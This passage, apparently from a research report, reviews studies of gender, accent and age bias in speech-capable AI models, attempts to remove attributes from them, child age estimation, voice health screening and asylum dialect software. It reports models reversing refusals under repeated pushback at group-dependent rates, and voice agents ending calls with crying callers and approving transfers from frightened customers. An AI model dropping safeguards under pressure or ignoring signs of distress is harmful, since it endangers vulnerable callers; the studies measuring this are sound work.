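Switching between a male and a female voice changed GPT-4o Audio's decision for about one speech in six. The score doesn't record which gender each change favoured, so the changes could have favoured men and women equally often. Wu and colleagues also did not subtract the difference between two takes of the same voice, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with gender. Even so, a model whose decisions change this easily is a poor choice for deciding on applications. An applicant rejected because of how a recording sounds has a fair complaint, even if the same thing happens to applicants of the other gender.

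The same study also tested what happens when a speaker disputes a refusal, as a caller might. The researchers took requests that the models had refused for every group and pushed back for up to four more turns. Qwen2.5-Omni reversed its refusal for 88% of older men, 71% of young men and 69% of young women. For GLM-4-Voice, the figures were 95%, 91% and 84%. A bank that tested only the agent's first answer would miss a difference like this.

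In *AudioTrust*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to make decisions about recruitment, university admissions and loans. On a scale from 0 (extremely unfair) to 1 (perfectly fair), the average score was 0.26. GPT-4o Audio scored 0.93 on questions about stereotypes but only 0.26 on decisions, which resembles the gap between overt and covert prejudice in text. But the team designed its decision scenarios to be extreme and also varied features such as background noise, which it treated as a sign of poverty. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat two ordinary loan applicants with different accents.

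GPT-4o can base a decision on a speaker's gender when told to. He et al. instructed it to offer male software engineers at least $80,000 and female ones at least $50,000, and its offers matched the speaker's gender 97.7% of the time. Gender made much less difference when GPT-4o had to advise speakers to become either a carpenter or a housekeeper. It recommended carpentry to about 75% of the men and 70% of the women.

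### Real voices and open answers

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) avoided two common weaknesses by using recordings of real people and letting 12 models answer freely. The gender recordings came from 91 actors who all spoke the same 12 sentences, and the accent recordings came from 406 people from six first-language groups who all read the same paragraph. The models suggested hobbies, wrote a story, cast the speaker in a television show, profiled them as a luxury shopper and assessed them as a job candidate. Another language model then picked out features of each answer, such as the hobbies or the salary level, and agreed with a human checker 97% of the time.

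For two groups, the score is the same distance $D$ that the bank calculated for its Edinburgh and Lagos callers, averaged over the features of the answer and multiplied by 100. For gender, the average score across models was 14.0 for hobbies and 1.9 for job candidates. DeSTA had the highest score, 45.9 for hobbies. It tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. A score of 46 means that the two groups' answers overlap by 54%, although Lin and colleagues say they barely overlap.

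Gender had a significant effect in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and task, and accent in 19. This doesn't prove that accent matters less, because each person in the accent test supplied only one recording, which makes real effects harder to detect. The average accent scores, 12.3 for hobbies and 2.3 for job candidates, are almost as high as those for gender, but they are probably partly noise. Two Gemma models scored above 15 for hobbies, but their accent effects weren't significant.

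The low scores for job candidates are encouraging but hard to interpret. The "interview response" was an actor's neutral sentence or a standard reading passage, and neither contains evidence of the speaker's fitness for a job. Most models responded by rating nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay. A model that gives everyone the same bland assessment will look fair, but it might behave differently with real interviews, where the answers provide grounds for telling candidates apart.

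### Why the studies disagree

The type of question explains much of the disagreement. When a model must choose one of four answers to an exam question, a slight difference in how it responds to a voice usually doesn't change its choice. The same difference could shorten a page of advice or replace one suggested hobby with another. Multiple-choice tests can therefore find little bias in a model whose open answers vary noticeably. Their results also depend on the order of the options, which adds variation unrelated to the speaker.

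Synthetic voices are another source of uncertainty, because a model might respond to flaws in the synthesis that vary with the accent. Some teams checked that the voices sound as intended, and a classifier recognised the accents in *VoiceBBQ* 94.8% of the time. Wei and colleagues repeated their English test with clones of three real speakers and got broadly similar results, although one model, Gemma 3n E2B, became much less sensitive to accent. Real recordings avoid this problem but differ in microphone, room and reading style. Using many speakers per group, as *VIBE* does, helps average out these differences.

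Automated judges make large tests practical but can miss differences that people notice. In the experiment with 12 cloned voices, Gemini and the human raters agreed on the least helpful of four replies 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But when Gemini picked the best and worst replies from each set, it found no significant differences between accents, whereas the human raters did. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* reports that judges given audio may not use the vocal evidence in it, so they could approve a reply that ignores a speaker's distress.

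The remaining disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. *RedVox* (2026) compares how safely and fairly eight speech models respond to men and women. Men got worse responses from gpt-realtime-2, and women got worse responses from Phi-4-multimodal. Both effects were small, and the other six models showed no significant difference. Averaging results across such models would suggest that gender has no effect, which would be wrong for gpt-realtime-2 and Phi-4-multimodal.

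### How large the effect is, and for whom

In current models, changing the voice probably shifts accuracy on factual questions by a few percentage points and affects open-ended advice and recommendations more. The evidence on decisions about the speaker is weaker. Wu and colleagues' scores suggest that somewhere between 5% and 20% of decisions can change with the voice, though that range includes changes due to noise. The scores don't suggest that models consistently favour one group. None of these experiments found an accent penalty as large as the one Baugh met when he phoned landlords in Woodside, but none tested anything close to a landlord's decision about a real caller.

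Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025. The newer gpt-realtime-2 appears mainly in tests of accuracy and safety, and none of the tests covers GPT-Live-1. Results for one generation of speech models may not hold for the next, since the racial gap in résumé screening reversed and then disappeared within three years.

The range of accents is narrow too. The speech tests with separate results for each accent cover mainstream American and British English, Indian and Australian English, and the English of people whose first languages include Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, Korean and Russian. They leave out spoken African American English, which has some of the strongest evidence of discrimination by human listeners. They also leave out Scottish accents and the working-class English accents that older British listeners rated lower. Wu and colleagues used a single "African" accent to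 represent a continent with hundreds of millions of English speakers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) includes Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin in a matched-guise test about housing, but only in written sentences generated by a language model. There is still no direct evidence about the bank's callers from Edinburgh and Lagos.

Outside English, BiasInEar includes two accents each of Mandarin and Korean, but its exam questions can't show whether a model gives some speakers worse advice. There is even less evidence on regional accents in Hindi, Arabic or Spanish, because studies of speakers of these languages have mostly tested their English.

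## Does stopping a model from perceiving or stating an attribute stop it from acting on it?

The speaker's voice affects the output of most speech models in these tests to some extent, and each of the four views implies something about how to prevent this. Supporters of an inference ban expect a model that cannot perceive gender to treat men and women alike. A company that only limits what its model states assumes that a model that won't name a speaker's gender won't act on it either. Advocates of awareness-based fairness expect some bias to remain when a developer hides the attribute, because word choice and transcription errors still partly reveal it. People who want to judge each use separately need a more capable model that perceives the attribute, uses it when the task requires and otherwise ignores it.

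Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing these expectations, one on gender and the other on gender and age. Neither measured stereotyping by accent, so the evidence for accent is weaker.

### Better gender detection, more stereotyping

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, assembled 1,370 clips in which men and women say the same words, and matched the speakers for accent and age. They played each clip to eight models and asked which of two terms better described the speaker. One term in each pair fits a stereotype of men and the other a stereotype of women. Half the pairs were adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional", and half were jobs, such as lawyer and legal assistant.

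The team scored each model with a log odds ratio:

$$\text{LOR} = \log \frac{N_{mM}\,N_{fF}}{N_{mF}\,N_{fM}}.$$

Here $N_{mM}$ is the number of times the model chose the masculine term for a male voice, $N_{fM}$ the number of times it chose the masculine term for a female voice, and so on. The score is 0 if the speaker's gender makes no difference, even when the model prefers masculine terms for everyone. A positive score means the choices follow the stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 0.63 for jobs. With that score, a model that chose the masculine job for 50% of women would choose it for 65% of men.

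Holtermann and colleagues also asked the models for each speaker's gender. Gemini Pro was right 99% of the time, Voxtral 53.5% and Llama-Omni 36%. Models that did badly had stereotyping scores close to 0, while those that did well generally scored much higher.

This pattern supports the argument for a ban, but it comes from comparing a handful of models that differ in many other ways, and the results for pitch complicate it. Across eight groups of clips sorted by pitch, Voxtral chose feminine adjectives for 50.5% of the lowest voices and 54.6% of the highest, and Llama-Omni's figures rose by a similar amount. The words spoken may have differed between the groups, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a model that cannot reliably name a speaker's gender may respond to pitch, one of the main cues to gender.

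### GPT-4o Audio's refusals

GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to name a speaker's gender, so Holtermann and colleagues left it out of their comparison of detection and stereotyping. But their detailed results show that the model's choice of terms still varied with the voice. It scored 0.09 for jobs and 0.05 for adjectives, both small but statistically significant. It chose the feminine job for 45.0% of the lowest voices and 51.5% of the highest.

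OpenAI's model refused to state the speaker's gender, but its output still depended on it. The effect was far weaker than in Gemini Pro. OpenAI's safeguards may be part of the reason, but confirming that would require testing a version of the model without them. Similarly, the models that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested could almost never name a speaker's accent, but they gave less helpful replies to speakers with some accents.

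### Names, voices and pitch

The same study compared voices with text. In place of each recording, four of the models received a transcript introduced by a common male or female first name. Gemini Pro's score for jobs was 0.23 with names and 0.63 with voices. On average, voices raised the four models' scores by 0.14 for jobs and 0.11 for adjectives. (The article's text has these two averages the wrong way round.)

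Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies bias, in the sense that a voice was usually a stronger cue to gender than a first name. GPT-4o Audio was the exception. Its bias score for jobs was 0.40 with names and 0.09 with voices. A bank that switched this model from audio to transcripts that included customers' names could therefore make its bias worse.

To test whether the sound itself caused the difference, the researchers took the highest voices, with a median pitch of 219 Hz, and lowered them in steps towards the 99 Hz of the lowest group. Gemini Pro had chosen feminine adjectives for 61.2% of the high voices and 46.7% of the low ones. Lowering the high voices reduced the first figure to 47.1%. All eight models showed a similar shift. Since the words of each clip stayed the same, this is good evidence that the sound affects the choice.

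The experiment is weaker evidence for a practical remedy. For each model, the paper reports the step that best matched the low voices, which on average came about 81% of the way down, so no single setting would work this well for every model. The software also shifted every frequency in the recording, so changes in resonance may account for part of the result.

### Telling a model the speaker's age

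A model may treat old and young speakers alike because it ignores their age or because it can't infer their age from their voices. Ambilduke and colleagues designed their benchmark, BASIS-Bench, to distinguish these cases. They gave each question to eight openly available models in four forms: a recording, a recording with a written label for the speaker's age or gender, a transcript, and a transcript with the label. Adding the label to a recording shows what changes when the model no longer has to infer the attribute. The transcripts show how the model behaves without any sound.

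In the stereotyping test, the model receives the start of a short first-person account and chooses a continuation. One continuation fits a stereotype about the speaker's group, for example that old people are forgetful or resist change, and another contradicts it. The table shows how often four models recognised elderly men's voices, and how often they chose the stereotyped continuation for those speakers in each mode. The ideal rate is half the time.

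| Model | Recognised as elderly | Transcript | Recording | Transcript and age | Recording and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 52.2% | 60.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 48.9% | 53.1% | 79.7% | 85.3% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 43.0% | 48.8% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.0% | 43.0% | 44.3% | 58.1% | 54.2% |

Qwen3-Omni could usually identify elderly speakers but showed little sign of stereotyping them until the prompt stated their age. Voxtral appeared fair largely because it could not detect age from voice. Audio Flamingo 3 never identified an elderly speaker either, but its responses stayed close to balanced even when the prompt stated the speaker's age, so improving its age detection might not make it much less fair.

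The results for young men suggest that age had little effect even on MOSS-Audio's 60.4%. The two groups can be compared directly because a continuation that fits the stereotype of an old man contradicts the stereotype of a young one. From recordings alone, MOSS-Audio chose the "old" continuation for 60.4% of elderly voices and 60.0% of young ones. Qwen3-Omni chose it for 53.1% and 53.0%. Both models perceived age, but it hardly affected their choices on this test.

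That is encouraging for anyone who wants models to perceive attributes without misusing them, but the separation was fragile. The age label brought out the stereotype even though the prompt did not ask the models to use the label. A voice agent that receives a customer's date of birth with the call might therefore treat him worse than an agent that only hears his voice. Advocates of awareness-based fairness can reply that only the auditor needs the label, not the agent.

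The models also failed to use attributes when they should have. In another part of BASIS-Bench, models were instructed to choose the product or health advice that matched the speaker's voice. Qwen3-Omni recognised the gender of 98.1% of the women and 95.6% of the men, but chose the matching answer for only 81.6% of the women and 40.1% of the men. When the gender was given in writing, it chose the matching answer at least 97.8% of the time for both.

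The voices in these tests were synthetic, with only about two per age group in the stereotyping test, and none of the eight models was from OpenAI or Google. Newer commercial models can also struggle to judge a speaker's age. According to *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age in 40 runs with four speakers, and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus relied on what the speakers said instead of how they sounded. If such a model treats old and young callers equally, it could stop doing so once its developer makes it better at recognizing age from voice.

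### Does the bias come from the voice or the text model?

Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that speech models inherit most of their stereotyping from the language models inside them. Replacing a transcript with a recording raised stereotyped choices by an average of 2.1 percentage points for women and lowered them by 1.4 points for men. That seems to contradict Holtermann and colleagues' finding that voice amplifies bias.

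The findings conflict partly because Holtermann compared voice with transcripts that came with a gendered name, while BASIS-Bench used plain transcripts that had no information about the speaker. The choice of models also matters, because BASIS-Bench did not include Gemini Pro, which had the largest voice effect.

Results for Qwen3-Omni suggest that a model's response to a speaker's gender also depends on the task. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) reports a log odds ratio of 0.24 for Qwen3-Omni on Holtermann's test, which asks it to describe the speaker. In BASIS-Bench, the model has to continue the speaker's account. Applying the same formula to its gender results there gives about 0.01 from the recording alone, which is almost no response to gender, and 0.53 with a written gender label.

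The two findings are compatible if the stereotype comes from the language model and the voice can trigger it, especially when the task is to judge the speaker. A refund agent that has to decide whether a caller is telling the truth has a task closer to Holtermann's than to BASIS-Bench's, so a good result on BASIS-Bench would not be enough to show that the agent doesn't stereotype callers.

### Replacing the voice with a transcript

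Holtermann and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans, half of them aged 60 or over, whether they would still use voice input after learning that a chatbot inferred attributes such as gender or age from their voice "and adjusted its responses based on that". Of those surveyed, 43.6% said they would avoid it. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 42.8% expressed strong concern, compared with 8.3% of daily users. Women were more hesitant than men. The question combined perceiving an attribute with acting on it, so the answers don't show how many people would accept a model that perceives their gender but treats everyone alike.

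The simplest way to withhold the voice from a model is to give it a transcript instead, as He and colleagues recommend for tasks that don't need the voice. A transcript hides age well but leaves some evidence of accent. In *SPARC*, GPT-5-mini judged from text whether speakers had the same accent and scored as high as 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The samples were 200 words long, though, and a caller disputing a single charge may say much less.

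Transcription errors are a more immediate problem. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that seven transcription tools had average word error rates of 17 to 31% on four videos of people with non-standard American accents. It also reports that subtitle errors lowered viewers' opinions of the speaker and the content. A transcript meant to protect a speaker from accent bias can therefore bring back some of the disadvantage, and readers may blame the speaker for the software's mistakes.

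The transcript also loses cues to emotion and sarcasm, but how much that matters depends on how well the model would have used them. Billa found that a cascaded system, using the words alone, identified the emotion in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* 51.8% of the time, while three open speech models that received the audio did so only 30.2 to 43.6% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than the cascaded system on emotion, but it detected sarcasm in television clips 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the cascaded system. A bank that replaced one of the open models with a cascaded system would have lost little, but the loss will grow as models get better at using tone.

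### Changing pitch and accent

A developer who wants to keep the tone of voice can alter the recording instead. Al Ali and colleagues shifted every speaker's voice to the same median pitch, 144 Hz. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at naming gender fell from 99.9% to 66.2%, still well above chance, probably because resonance also indicates gender. The change also lowered scores on a general test of audio understanding by 4 to 6 percentage points in all three models they tested.

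Accent is harder to remove because it affects vowels, consonants and rhythm. Voice anonymisers, which disguise who is speaking, often leave it in place. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) tested several anonymisers on 1,300 clips in 13 English accents. A classifier identified the accent correctly in 57% of the original clips. After one anonymiser, it was right for 28% of all clips and 62% of those from speakers from England. Another anonymiser reduced its overall accuracy to 7.7%, the same as guessing among 13 accents.

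Two of the anonymisers pushed other accents towards American and Canadian ones, which were common in their training data, so even successful removal was not neutral. A Canadian speaker can keep their accent and still be protected, unlike a speaker from Hong Kong. Bakari and colleagues measured only what a classifier could recognise, so their results don't show whether a speech model would treat the disguised speakers more equally.

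Anonymisers can also leave other attributes exposed. *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) proposes scoring anonymisers on how well ready-made classifiers can still infer traits such as age range, sex and dialect. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson point out in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* (2026) that even wrong guesses can harm privacy. If software always mistakes a 30-year-old woman's disguised voice for a 50-year-old man's, that error can help someone link her recordings.

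Some products change accents on purpose. *PHONOS* (2026) describes a system that neutralises foreign accents during live conversation, and companies such as Sanas sell similar software to call centres for their agents' voices. Changing an accent can benefit the speaker. In the hiring experiment by Taveras and colleagues, employers offered more for the same worker's answers when software gave the worker a neutral American accent.

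The main objection to accent-conversion software is that it changes the worker's accent to suit the customer's prejudice. It may also make that prejudice harder to challenge, because customers never learn that the competent person helping them has the accent they look down on. An agent who is tired of abuse might reasonably want the software anyway, so it matters a lot whether the agent or the employer decides to switch it on. A bank has less excuse for converting callers' accents before its own model processes the speech, because it could fix the model instead.

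### Erasing gender inside the model

Al Ali and colleagues tried to remove gender from the audio encoders of three speech models. They attached a small classifier that tried to read the speaker's gender from the encoder's output. As the classifier learned to do this, they changed the encoder to make it fail. They left the rest of the model unchanged, and also trained the encoder to keep the model's answers correct. At each step, the encoder's parameters $\theta$ changed according to

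$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bigl(\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{answer}} - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{gender}}\bigr).$$

$L_{\text{answer}}$ measures errors in the model's answers, and $L_{\text{gender}}$ measures errors in the classifier's guesses. The minus sign before $\alpha$ moves the encoder in the direction that increases the classifier's errors. The other symbols set the step size and the weight of the two goals.

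They then tried an approach closer to what advocates of judging each use separately would want. They trained another version of each model to imitate the original on ordinary audio tasks and the gender-blind version on questions that invite stereotypes, such as why a speaker is in a kindergarten. This version should perceive gender but ignore it when it is irrelevant. Each cell in the table shows how often the model named the speaker's gender correctly, then its log odds ratio for stereotyping.

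| Model | Original | Gender removed | Trained to ignore gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5% / 0.40 | 46.0% / 0.10 | 70.4% / 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9% / 0.24 | 54.5% / 0.10 | 99.9% / 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4% / 0.25 | 50.8% / 0.18 | 93.4% / 0.21 |

Removing gender reduced stereotyping in all three models, which is the best direct evidence for the idea behind an inference ban. But the models could still have perceived gender even though their accuracy in identifying it was near 50%. Nemotron declined to answer for 37.1% of the clips and correctly identified gender in 80.8% of the rest. Qwen3-Omni answered "female" 95.5% of the time.

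Removing gender information lowered general audio understanding by less than 4 points in two models and improved it in Qwen2-Audio. Two of the modified models used the wrong pronoun more often when describing a speaker, and Qwen3-Omni tended to avoid pronouns. A model that can't detect a speaker's gender should say "they", but the models did not reliably learn to do so.

Training the models to perceive gender and ignore it worked much less well. Only Qwen2-Audio improved substantially, and it also became worse at naming gender. For the other two models, more than 80% of the versions saved during training were more biased than the original. Al Ali and colleagues used the same test to choose the least biased acceptable versions and to report their results, so the small improvements in the table may be partly luck. They blame the poor results on their training data, which rewarded short, confident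 answers and contained stereotypes, so better data might help.

Erasing an attribute can also damage unrelated abilities. Billa removed the directions that carry pitch and loudness from Ultravox's internal vectors. The model's accuracy at recognising emotion fell by only 3.1 points, which suggests that it had hardly been using those directions for this task. But its accuracy on spoken commonsense questions fell from 70.4% to 50.8%, although these questions don't depend on tone. The questions used synthetic voices, which may have exaggerated the damage. Parekh's earlier attempt to weaken the accent signal inside a speech recogniser did not close the performance gap between accents.

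Masking that works for one attribute may not work for another. *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines* (Sepanta and Brutti, 2026) tested how well a classifier could infer demographic and emotional attributes from different stages of systems that combine speech processing with a language model. How much leaked and how much masking helped both depended on the attribute and the stage. A developer who has removed gender from the encoder's output should therefore test for accent separately, and test the later stages too.

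### Which steps developers can control today

Stating an attribute is easier to control separately than perceiving it or acting on it. OpenAI got GPT-4o Audio to stop stating a speaker's gender, but the model kept responding to it.

Developers can limit what a model perceives about a speaker, mainly by withholding the audio, but this also removes the speaker's tone. They can also weaken a speech model's perception of gender and reduce bias along with it. Nobody has shown that they can do the same for accent without harming speech recognition.

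What a model does with an attribute matters most to the caller, and developers cannot yet reliably stop a model from acting on an attribute it can still perceive. Qwen3-Omni came close to ignoring age, but a single written label was enough to make it act on age again, and training models to ignore gender barely changed two of the three tested. For now, it is safer to let only the recogniser hear the caller's accent and to send the refund model only the transcript, without the customer's name or age. The bank would still have to compare refunds across accents, because the recogniser's mistakes could put some callers at a disadvantage.

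## When acting on a voice helps the speaker and when it harms

Giving a bank's agent only a transcript protects callers from some accent bias, but it also hides the fear in a customer's voice when someone is forcing her to send money. Whether a system should act on a voice depends partly on the consequences for the speaker, which can range from an extra security question to a rejected asylum claim.

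### Crying callers and frightened customers

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (June 2026), Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested what live voice systems do when a caller's tone contradicts the words. They gave GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash three jobs each. As a 911 dispatcher, the system returned a dropped call and reached someone who was crying but insisted that everything was fine. As a bank's fraud officer, it had to confirm an $8,400 transfer with a customer who sounded frightened. As a recruiter for a food drive, it spoke to someone who sarcastically agreed to help. Each scenario also had a version in which the caller opened with the same words but sounded calm or sincere.

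All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs, as they did with the calm caller. They approved 19 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice, and every time they signed up the speaker who sarcastically offered to volunteer.

Three of the four systems could identify the emotion when asked. The researchers played each opening clip 20 times and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no mistakes, and GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini also told the two versions apart reliably. Omni Flash called both the frightened and the calm customer frightened every time. A language model given only the words never answered "distressed" or "frightened", so the successful systems were evidently using the sound. These three systems could name the emotion but did not let it affect their answers, whereas GPT-4o Audio declined to name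 a speaker's gender but let it affect its answers.

Bartelds and colleagues then tried two instructions. The weaker one told the system to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. In the bank case, the stronger one also told it not to approve a transfer based on words alone if the customer's tone suggested pressure. The table shows how many of the five transfers requested in a frightened voice each system held back.

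| System | No instruction | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The stronger instruction helped, but each system also failed to approve one of its five calm transfers. Under the weaker instruction, GPT Realtime 2 held back three calm transfers and three frightened ones, so it had become more cautious with calm and frightened customers alike. The dispatchers hardly changed. Across both instructions, they kept one crying call in 40 open, although they mentioned the caller's distress more often before hanging up.

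The experiment was small, with five runs per condition, and used only synthetic voices. Repeating one clip shows how consistently a system responds to that clip, not how it would treat frightened people in general. The prompts may also have encouraged the systems to finish quickly, since the dispatcher prompt described a "short, routine callback". But systems from three companies made the same choice in 119 of 120 runs without extra instructions, which is good reason not to rely on them to notice a caller in danger.

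Accent and age gave similar results. Five speakers with Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most 1 of 15 runs per speaker, and it called an Australian voice Italian, citing vocal features that weren't in the recording. Omni Plus was right in 13 runs for the Indian voice, 10 each for the Australian and French voices, 2 for the Nigerian voice and none for the Mandarin voice. Five human listeners chose the right accent in 19 of 25 judgements.

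When lines written for a preschooler were read in four older adults' voices, Gemini gave an adult age in 19 of 40 runs and GPT Realtime 2 in none. The passages were full of misleading clues, so these figures don't measure accuracy in ordinary conversation. They do suggest that a child could pass for an adult by talking like one.

### Children's voices

A system that recognises a child can use simpler words, avoid adult subjects and suggest asking a parent. Young children tend to talk to AI instead of typing (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026, *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*), and young people trust online sources more than adults do. OpenAI and Meta now build age prediction into their products to decide which safeguards apply. OpenAI's testers also tried "child-coded voice" on GPT-Live, but the company published no results.

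Companies face growing legal pressure to know whether their users are children. American law gives extra protection to children under 13, and the UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for content restricted to adults. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which has faced a long court challenge, lets companies either estimate users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. Stewart and colleagues point out that none of these laws sets an acceptable error rate.

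General-purpose models sometimes misjudged the ages of American children under 13 from recordings of their speech. With about 30 seconds of speech from 8- to 11-year-olds, GPT-4o Audio Preview classified the child as over 13 in 2.5% of its answers, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in 5.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.6%. With six seconds, the figures rose to 42.5%, 29.7% and 15.5%.

Those rates leave out refusals, which a real product has to handle. For the children whose age GPT-4o declined to judge, defaulting to "child" would lower the 42.5% to 14.7%, and defaulting to "adult" would raise it to 80.1%.

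Retries also weaken an age check. In a test with background noise, Gemini judged 5- to 10-year-olds to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers, but 19 of the 28 children got at least one such answer in 27 attempts. A product could require the model both to estimate an age of 13 or more and to answer "yes" when asked whether the speaker is over 13. Requiring both brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, but 23.6% of children still passed Nemotron's check at least once on the six-second clips.

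A check can also fail without anyone noticing. When a defect in a software library garbled the recordings that Stewart and colleagues sent to Gemini, the model returned no error message. It gave well-formed answers that put the children's average age at 36.8, when it was actually 7.4.

Removing the audio would make it harder to protect children. Using only transcripts of the 30-second clips, Gemini and GPT-4o each classified more than half of the children as over 13. Giving the refund model a transcript instead of audio therefore hides the caller's accent but also removes some of the best evidence that the caller is a child.

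The study included no adults, so it can't show how often these models would mistake an adult for a child. That error matters because most callers are adults. Suppose that 2% of the bank's callers are children, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. Then

$$P(\text{child}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27.$$

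Out of 10,000 callers, the detector flags 180 of the 200 children and 490 of the 9,800 adults, so nearly three in four of the people it flags are adults.

If the agent responds with simpler wording, those 490 adults get plainer answers than they needed, and a few may feel patronised. If it locks the account, all 490 lose access to their money so that the bank can stop 180 children. There are about 2.7 of these adults for every child, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps each child at least 2.7 times as much as it harms each adult. Simpler wording could meet that threshold, but locking the account almost certainly wouldn't, especially as the bank could ask for a passcode instead.

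The mistakes would also affect the same people repeatedly, probably including many women with high voices. An adult flagged as a child needs a quick way to correct the error, and the bank needs to remember the correction. A bank already has its customers' dates of birth, so it needs the voice mainly to notice when a child is using a parent's account. A chatbot with anonymous users has less information about them, and a child who wants adult content has a reason to lie about her age.

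### Depression and Parkinson's disease

Doctors have long noticed that depressed people may speak more slowly, say less and vary their pitch less, according to *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*. Tired people may speak this way too, which is one reason a voice test that works in a study can fail elsewhere.

*Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* tested an existing depression model on recordings of pregnant people and compared its scores with two questionnaires. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen person without depression, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the same speakers and recordings, the model reached 0.645 against a version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, but only 0.510 against the PHQ-8, a general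 depression questionnaire. Such general questionnaires also count physical symptoms that pregnancy itself can cause.

Other results are more promising. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports accuracy comparable to a standard questionnaire among Brazilian speakers, but acknowledges that its sample had limited diversity. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier studies were small and highly controlled. Its own study took place at a large American health insurer and provider, but the model analysed what patients said as well as how they sounded, so the results can't show what the voice alone contributes. Some of the researchers also work for Ellipsis Health, which develops such tests. A review, *Voice and speech as digital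 biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026), treats prediction scores as only part of what makes a test ready for patients, along with how it gets people to speak and whether its findings hold in other data.

Detecting Parkinson's disease from voice is clearly less accurate outside the laboratory. Studies with laboratory-quality recordings have accurately distinguished patients from healthy people. *Developing a large scale population screening tool for the assessment of Parkinson's disease using telephone-quality voice* (Arora, Baghai-Ravary and Tsanas, 2019) used phone recordings from 1,483 people with the disease and 8,300 without it. The best method correctly identified 64.9% of the people with the disease and 68.0% of those without it.

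About 1% of people over 60 have Parkinson's. If a bank ran that test on every caller over 60, only about 2% of the people it flagged would have the disease. In a clinic where 20% of the patients have it, about a third of the flagged patients would. The share is higher in the clinic because people usually go there with symptoms.

A patient who requests a voice test for an illness learns the result, and a doctor can follow it up with an examination. If a bank screens a caller's voice for illness without telling her, she may learn nothing, while the bank gains a reason to refuse her a loan, so even a correct result could hurt her. The case for requiring consent is stronger for health than for accent, because people often can't tell what their voice reveals about their health and may not know they are ill.

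In the United States and the EU, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose an illness, and most such products need clearance or certification before sale. A "wellness" app that makes no medical claim can often avoid those checks. The pregnancy study warns that companies may start selling depression screening faster than researchers can validate it. The EU exempts medical and safety uses from its ban on emotion recognition at work, but a test with a medical purpose can still be inaccurate.

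### Dialect recognition in asylum cases

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used dialect recognition software since 2017 to help check where asylum seekers come from. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) explains the procedure, which applies to people over 14 whose identity documents are missing or doubtful. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue. The software, DIAS, compares the recording with models of five Arabic dialects, Dari and Persian. It might report that the speech is 85% likely to be Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. Officials put the report in the applicant's file and use it to prepare questions for the asylum interview.

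BAMF introduced the software after a scandal. Manzotti recounts in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin* that Franco A., a German far-right extremist, had pretended to be Syrian and received protection. A dialect test might have exposed him, but so might an Arabic-speaking interviewer. The software can also help truthful applicants who have no passport, because its report may support their account.

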